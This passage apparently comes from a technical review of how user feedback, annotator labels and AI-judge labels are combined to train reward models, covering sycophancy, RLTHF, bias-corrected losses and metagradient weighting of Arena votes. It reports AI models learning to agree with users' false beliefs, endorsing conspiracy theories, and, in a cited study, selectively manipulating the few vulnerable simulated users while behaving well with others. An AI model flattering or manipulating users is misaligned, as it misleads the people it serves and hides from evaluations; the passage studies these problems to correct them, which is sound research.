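The policy agrees far more often than the annotators would have. If 60% of annotators had preferred the correction, the same pressure at β = 10 would have cut agreement to less than 1%. More labels wouldn't change either result, because the annotators share the preference.

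To see how common the harmful case is, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correct answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of prompts. Increasing N in best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. This may also explain the mixed results for Claude 2, since the overall effect depends on which kind of prompt is more common.

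Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, doubt that human preference data are the main cause. They point out that agreement is often right, and they assessed whether the user's claim was valid in more than 40,000 examples from three datasets. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The gap was often largest where the user was right. In Community Alignment, a newer dataset with annotators from five countries, the gap was only 1.5 points. Its annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to false claims about morals or relationships, but Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer to such claims by 23 points.

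These results weaken the claim that people in general reward flattery, but they don't rule out amplification. With ties excluded, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in Anthropic's data, close to the 60% in the calculation. A reward model that learns to score agreement highly from cases where the user was right may also do so where the user is wrong.

Community Alignment's annotators showed almost no preference for sycophantic answers, although they too were asked to choose between answers. This contrast with other datasets also counts against *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), which argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy because the fault lies in asking people which answer is better. The paper is right that more data from the same people would not help.

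Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone who believes a false claim is likely to prefer an answer that repeats it. If they are right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are especially prone to the bias, since nearly all of them come from the person who wrote the prompt.

### Approval now and usefulness later

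Users usually give an answer a thumbs-up when they read it, before they find out whether it was any good. Code that looks right may fail the next day, and encouragement to confront a relative may feel good until the conversation happens. Forum votes have an advantage because they keep arriving after people have tried the answer, and most come from people other than the one who asked.

In a later study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal judgements and decisions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-ups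 than average.

In about 50 cases, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and many later came back regretting it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up for the draft would have recorded only their earlier approval.

OpenAI promised in its first post to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with the regretted messages, but not with every kind of harm. In about 50 other cases, users had come to believe conspiracy theories or other false stories that Claude had endorsed, and had acted on them. Most still believed the stories and expressed no regret, so they might have given another thumbs-up if asked a month later.

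Average satisfaction can also hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users could be manipulated, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. This would barely show in a trial that averaged over all users.

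### Correcting user feedback instead of discarding it

As one remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing this agreement while changing the policy as little as possible. In the simplified example, the right penalty is log(0.6/0.4), which exactly cancels the annotators' preference. However, a program has to detect both the false belief and the agreement, and a strongly optimised policy may exploit the program's mistakes. The researchers have not yet trained a policy with this penalty.

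Another option is to change the mix of data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often users are right in each part of a dataset, giving more weight to examples in which a good answer disagrees with the user, and drawing annotators from a wider population. None of these steps requires discarding the users' ratings.

Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't necessarily avoid the same bias, because the judge's instructions can introduce it. In an experiment with a small Llama model, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values likely to favour sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness. They wrote some grading instructions that stressed these values and others that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, the model trained with the instructions that stressed them agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often.

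User feedback is worth keeping because it covers what people really ask, comes from a far more varied group than any team of annotators, and keeps arriving as the policy changes, so it doesn't go out of date like a purchased dataset. Complaints may be more useful than praise. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a developer can have an annotator or a program identify the problem before using the rating as a label. Thumbs-ups need more caution, particularly in conversations about personal decisions or disputed facts, where the user's approval is the weakest evidence that the answer was right.

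## Arena's mixed dataset: weighting human and AI labels by usefulness

A developer who collects users' votes usually also has labels from annotators and AI judges. Simply combining them in one training set may not help, as Lee and colleagues found when they mixed human and AI labels. Researchers have since tried to get more out of such mixtures by choosing which pairs people label or how much weight each label gets.

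### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

If an AI judge already labels the easy pairs correctly, people's time is better spent on the pairs it probably got wrong. To find those pairs, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (*RLTHF*, 2025) had GPT-4o label a whole dataset, trained a reward model on its labels, and sorted the pairs by how far the reward model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. They treated a label as doubtful if this gap was small or negative, as in the earlier search for wrong labels in Anthropic's comparisons.

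The researchers automatically reversed the labels with the most negative gaps and sent the next most doubtful pairs to people. They then trained a new reward model on the human labels and the more reliable AI labels, leaving out many of the uncertain pairs in between. They included each human-labelled pair several times so that the far more numerous AI labels would not outweigh the human ones. After a few rounds on a quarter of the data, they used the latest reward model to relabel the full dataset.

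People labelled only 6% of the pairs in Anthropic's comparisons and 7% in a set of Reddit summaries. The researchers then trained policies with DPO. The table shows how often an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred each policy's answers to the starting model's.

| Labels | Anthropic's comparisons | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
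| GPT-4o, plus human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The few human labels evidently did little until the extra copies and omitted pairs gave them more weight than the other labels. On Anthropic's comparisons, five rounds of the full method raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. With the same number of human labels but neither the copying nor the omissions, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels (75.7%).

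An accuracy of 87.7% is suspiciously high for this dataset, since Meta's reward model reached only 72% on it. The "human" labels in this experiment were therefore probably much more consistent than the crowdworkers' original choices, and real annotators' corrections might not be as clean.

### Subtracting the AI judge's errors

Sorting pairs by score gap can miss a bias that the reward model has learned from the AI judge. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, instead measure the judge's errors on pairs that have both a human and an AI label. They then train the policy on

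corrected loss = A − (B − C)

where A is the average loss on the AI-labelled pairs, B is the average loss on the human-labelled pairs using the AI's labels, and C is the loss on those same pairs using the human labels. If the judge always agreed with people, B would equal C and the correction would disappear. If the judge favours bullet points, B − C contains that preference, and subtracting it offsets the same preference in A. A further factor allows for differences between the answers in the two sets.

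To test this, the researchers randomly reversed 40% of the labels in a set of human comparisons, then restored the correct labels on a fifth of the pairs. A summarisation policy trained on the plain mixture beat the reference summaries 65.0% of the time. A policy trained with the corrected loss beat them 78.8% of the time, close to the 80.4% for a policy trained on entirely correct labels.

However, the method was not designed to correct random reversals. In a more realistic test, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters acted as the AI judge and one with 30 billion stood in for people. Their labels matched on 62% of pairs. The policy's win rate was 72.3% with the plain mixture, 79.1% with the correction, and 83.7% when the larger model had labelled everything. The larger model also judged the results, so this test shows that the method can recover a stronger model's preferences, but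 not necessarily people's.

### A weight for every comparison

Some AI labels are more useful than others, and so are some human ones. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, therefore give each comparison its own weight. If ℓ_i is the Bradley–Terry loss on comparison i and w_i is its weight, the reward model minimises

w_1ℓ_1 + w_2ℓ_2 + … + w_nℓ_n

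Discarding pairs with a filter, as in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, amounts to allowing only the weights 0 and 1.

The researchers choose the weights using a small set of comparisons whose labels they consider especially good, which they keep out of the reward model's training data. A comparison in the main dataset gains weight if counting it more heavily would make the trained reward model better at predicting these trusted labels.

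Finding this out by trial and error would take a separate training run for every comparison. The metagradient gives the answer for all of them at once. It measures how much the loss on the trusted set, L′, would change after training if each weight were slightly higher, and a computer calculates it by tracing the effect back through the training steps. All weights start at 1, and each update is

new w_i = max(0, old w_i − η × ∂L′/∂w_i)

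where η controls the size of the change. If extra weight on a comparison would raise the trusted loss, its weight falls, though never below zero.

Suppose a simple reward model scores answers only on accuracy and length, and starts with no preference for either. In the one trusted comparison, a short accurate answer beats a long false one, so the winner is ahead by 1 on accuracy and behind by 1 on length. For a single small training step, another comparison's weight changes in proportion to its winner's lead in accuracy minus its winner's lead in length.

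| Comparison in the main dataset | Lead in accuracy | Lead in length | Relative change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer beats a false one of the same length | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Long accurate answer beats a short false one | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Long false answer beats a short accurate one | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The label in the second row is correct, but the comparison gains no weight because it doesn't show whether the answer won for its accuracy or its length. The weights therefore measure how much a comparison helps predict the trusted labels, not whether its own label is correct.

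### Shorter segments and a rule for new data

Tracing effects back through a complete training run for every update would take a lot of computation, so Driss and colleagues usually divide the run into ten or twenty segments. At the end of each segment, they calculate the metagradient for that segment only and adjust the label weights before continuing. After the last segment, they restart the reward model from the beginning but keep the label weights. With ten segments, they can adjust these weights ten times per run instead of once.

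The method worked much worse when the segments approached a single training step in length, presumably because a comparison's effect on the finished reward model is hard to see from one step. The researchers suggest that this partly explains why some earlier attempts to learn weights failed.

Individual weights also can't be applied to comparisons collected later, so the researchers learn a rule for computing weights. An existing language model represents the content of the prompt and each of the two answers as 1,536 numbers. The rule multiplies each of these 4,608 numbers by a learned coefficient, adds the results and a learned constant to get a total s, and sets the weight to log(1 + e^s), which is always positive. The rule has only 4,609 learned numbers, however large the dataset grows. On about 45,000 comparisons, it worked about as well as individual weights.

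Because the rule adds separate contributions from the prompt and each answer, it can favour mathematics prompts or a certain style of answer, but it can't account for whether an answer fits its prompt. It probably selects data more by topic and style than by whether the labels are correct. *DataRater* (2025) had already used metagradients to estimate the value of the text used to train language models before any preference training, and reduced the computation needed by up to 46.6%.

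### Human votes and Gemini's labels

The main dataset came from Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The company behind it, then called LMArena, released about 140,000 votes from April to July 2025, with prompts in more than 100 languages (LMArena, 2025). Driss and colleagues combined these with an earlier release and removed ties and longer conversations, which left 155,577 votes. They also had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, label the same pairs, and it agreed with the voters 68% of the time.

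For their main experiment, they trained reward models with 0.5 billion parameters on 45,000 human votes, on 110,000 Gemini labels for other pairs, and on both together. They used more AI labels because those cost less. The trusted set was 3,000 Arena votes on expert-level prompts, and they tested the models on another 547 such votes.

Without weights, the reward model trained only on human votes had the lowest test loss. The one trained only on Gemini's labels did badly, and the one trained on the mixture fell between them or, at best, matched the human-vote model. With weights, the Gemini-label model came much closer to the human-vote model, and the mixture model had the lowest loss. The paper plots these losses without giving the values, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

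The test favoured human votes because its labels were also Arena votes. When Gemini disagreed with the voters, the test counted Gemini as wrong even if it had picked the more accurate answer. The weights may therefore have worked partly by selecting the Gemini labels that best matched Arena voters' tastes.

The weighted reward models also had the advantage of using the 3,000 trusted votes, which the unweighted ones did not. In a separate experiment with 33,000 human votes and a trusted set about science, mathematics and coding, the researchers tested whether trusted comparisons would be more useful as ordinary training data. For every number of trusted comparisons they tried, using 250 to set the weights and training on the rest worked best. At least in that experiment, the benefit did not come simply from having more data.

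### Votes from bots

Arena also supplied 10,000 examples that it had flagged as coming from bots or from people trying to manipulate the results. The researchers mixed these with between 10,000 and 100,000 ordinary votes. Without weights, the flagged votes could make the reward model worse, especially when there were few ordinary votes. Weighting undid the damage in almost every case. The weights on the bots' votes fell during training, although the training data didn't mark which votes came from bots.

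Adjusting the weights for too long can also worsen results. When the researchers used all 155,577 human votes, the first few updates improved results on the expert test, but later ones worsened them even as the trusted loss kept falling. With over 150,000 weights and only 3,000 trusted votes, the weights can adapt to the quirks of individual trusted votes. The researchers used another 100 comparisons to decide when to stop.

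### Adapting everyday votes to science and code

The other trusted set covered science, mathematics and coding. Some of its labels came from the specialists who annotated HelpSteer3, and others were based on whether an answer to a mathematics problem was correct. The researchers used 6,796 comparisons to set the weights and the same number for testing.

A reward model trained on all the human votes without weighting had a test loss of 0.6631, hardly better than guessing (0.693). Weighting the votes lowered the loss to 0.5572. The typical probability that the reward model gave to the better answer rose from 51.5% to 57.3% (the geometric means, e^−0.6631 and e^−0.5572). This is a clear gain from the same votes, but the reward model was still unsure about most pairs. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee better rankings, because a reward model can lower its loss by becoming less confident in its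 mistakes without correcting them.

In a different setup with the same votes and subject, the researchers tested weighting against three methods that estimate how each comparison affects the trusted loss and keep only the best comparisons. Weighting reached a test loss of 0.578. The other methods came closest to that when they removed only a tenth of the votes.

| Selection method | Loss when keeping 10% of votes | Loss when keeping 90% |
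|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 1.023 | 0.619 |
| Influence functions | 1.764 | 0.627 |
| TracIn | 1.739 | 0.643 |

Keeping only a tenth of the votes made the reward models much worse than guessing. One likely reason is that the shorter answer had won in 81% of the pairs that TracIn kept, compared with 40% of the original pairs. A reward model trained on that selection could learn to prefer short answers, and would then be confidently wrong whenever the longer one was better. Memorisation may also have contributed, because the researchers repeated the remaining votes to keep the amount of training equal.

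Weighting beat the best selection method on all four training sets tested, by between 0.025 and 0.041, but it took more computing power. On 77,000 votes, it needed about 58 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) before it gave a better result than any option that used less computing power. That is a modest amount for a reward model of this size, but it would grow quickly with larger models.

### From small reward models to larger ones

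To avoid this cost, Driss and colleagues learned weights with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and reused them to train reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The data were 45,000 human votes and 5,000 science, mathematics and coding comparisons. Both the individual weights and the rule lowered the test loss at every size. The rule also helped when they applied it to the full set of human votes, most of which had not been used to learn it.

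A developer could therefore learn a rule once on a small model and apply it to new votes. But 7 billion parameters is small by the standards of 2026, and Alibaba's experiments with forum votes showed that a large model can learn from data that barely help a small one. If a 0.5-billion-parameter model can't learn from a subtle comparison between two proofs, that comparison will get little weight, even though a much larger model might learn from it.

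### Optimising for a ranking

The trusted measure can also be based on rankings instead of a loss on individual comparisons. Arena uses its votes to rank language models, so the researchers also chose weights that made a reward model's average scores put those models in the right order. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

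The correlation was 0.541 without weights, 0.565 with weights chosen to lower the ordinary loss, and 0.625 with weights chosen for the ranking. Training the reward model directly on the ranking gave only 0.325, probably because a ranking of whole models gives little information about which of two particular answers is better. When the researchers repeated the test with nine other groups of held-out models, the median correlations for the first three methods were 0.83, 0.88 and 0.95.

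A good ranking is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because a reward model could rank language models well by recognising the writing style of the strongest ones without detecting their mistakes. Testing on models left out of the weighting reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since new models often write like older ones from the same company.

### Whose judgement the trusted set contains

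The trusted set determines what counts as a good answer. In the example with accuracy and length, the long false answer lost weight because the trusted annotator had preferred the short accurate one, and it would have gained weight if the annotator had chosen the other way. Because 3,000 trusted votes control the weights of 155,577 others, a bias shared by the trusted votes matters far more than the same bias in 3,000 votes from the main dataset.

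The expert votes are less reliable than they sound. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, a language model classifies about 5.5% of prompts as expert-level from their text alone. Nobody checks whether the voter is an expert or whether the winning answer is correct. One published example is a request to explain how a theorem about fixed points proves that games have a Nash equilibrium. A student could well have written that prompt, and might vote for a fluent proof with a gap in it. If people who ask hard questions tend to favor confident or heavily formatted answers, the method will give more weight to votes and Gemini labels that also favor such answers.

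The science and coding set has more reliable labels but covers far fewer kinds of tasks. Comparisons about condolence letters or risky requests can be given less weight without raising the loss on this set, so a reward model adapted to it may become worse at judging those comparisons. A developer building a general assistant would need trusted comparisons for everything the assistant is supposed to do well.

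With a good trusted set, weighting can remove some shared biases that more data would only reinforce. Driss and colleagues prove this for a simplified linear model in which about half the training labels are correct and the others share a small systematic error. Training on everything and then fine-tuning on a small trusted set leaves some of the error, however large the dataset becomes. If the developer instead picks the part of the dataset that gives the lowest loss on the trusted set, the error shrinks towards zero, even with four trusted examples.

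The proof assumes that the trusted labels are correct, that enough of the training labels are free of the error, and that the developer can try every possible selection, which is impossible in real training. If an AI judge makes the same mistake on every question of a certain kind, weighting can only remove the influence of those labels, because weights can't be negative. Xia and colleagues' correction can offset the mistake if people have labelled some questions of that kind.

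### Commercial ties and untrained policies

All seven authors have ties to companies that could benefit from the method. Four are affiliated with Arena, whose votes become more valuable if developers can automatically filter out the bad ones. The other three work for Hiddenweights, a start-up that is looking for customers and aims to automate the creation of training data and reward models. These ties are no reason to dismiss the results, but they make independent replication more important.

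Driss and colleagues also trained no policies with their reward models. They measured loss on held-out comparisons and agreement with Arena's rankings, which don't show whether a policy would write better answers. A mixture with a lower test loss could make the policy better at pleasing Arena's voters, or it could make little difference. The more accurate reward models in Lee and colleagues' experiment made little difference to their policies. Both Xu and colleagues and Xia and colleagues found that better use of mixed labels improved their policies, but they relied on AI judges to compare the answers.
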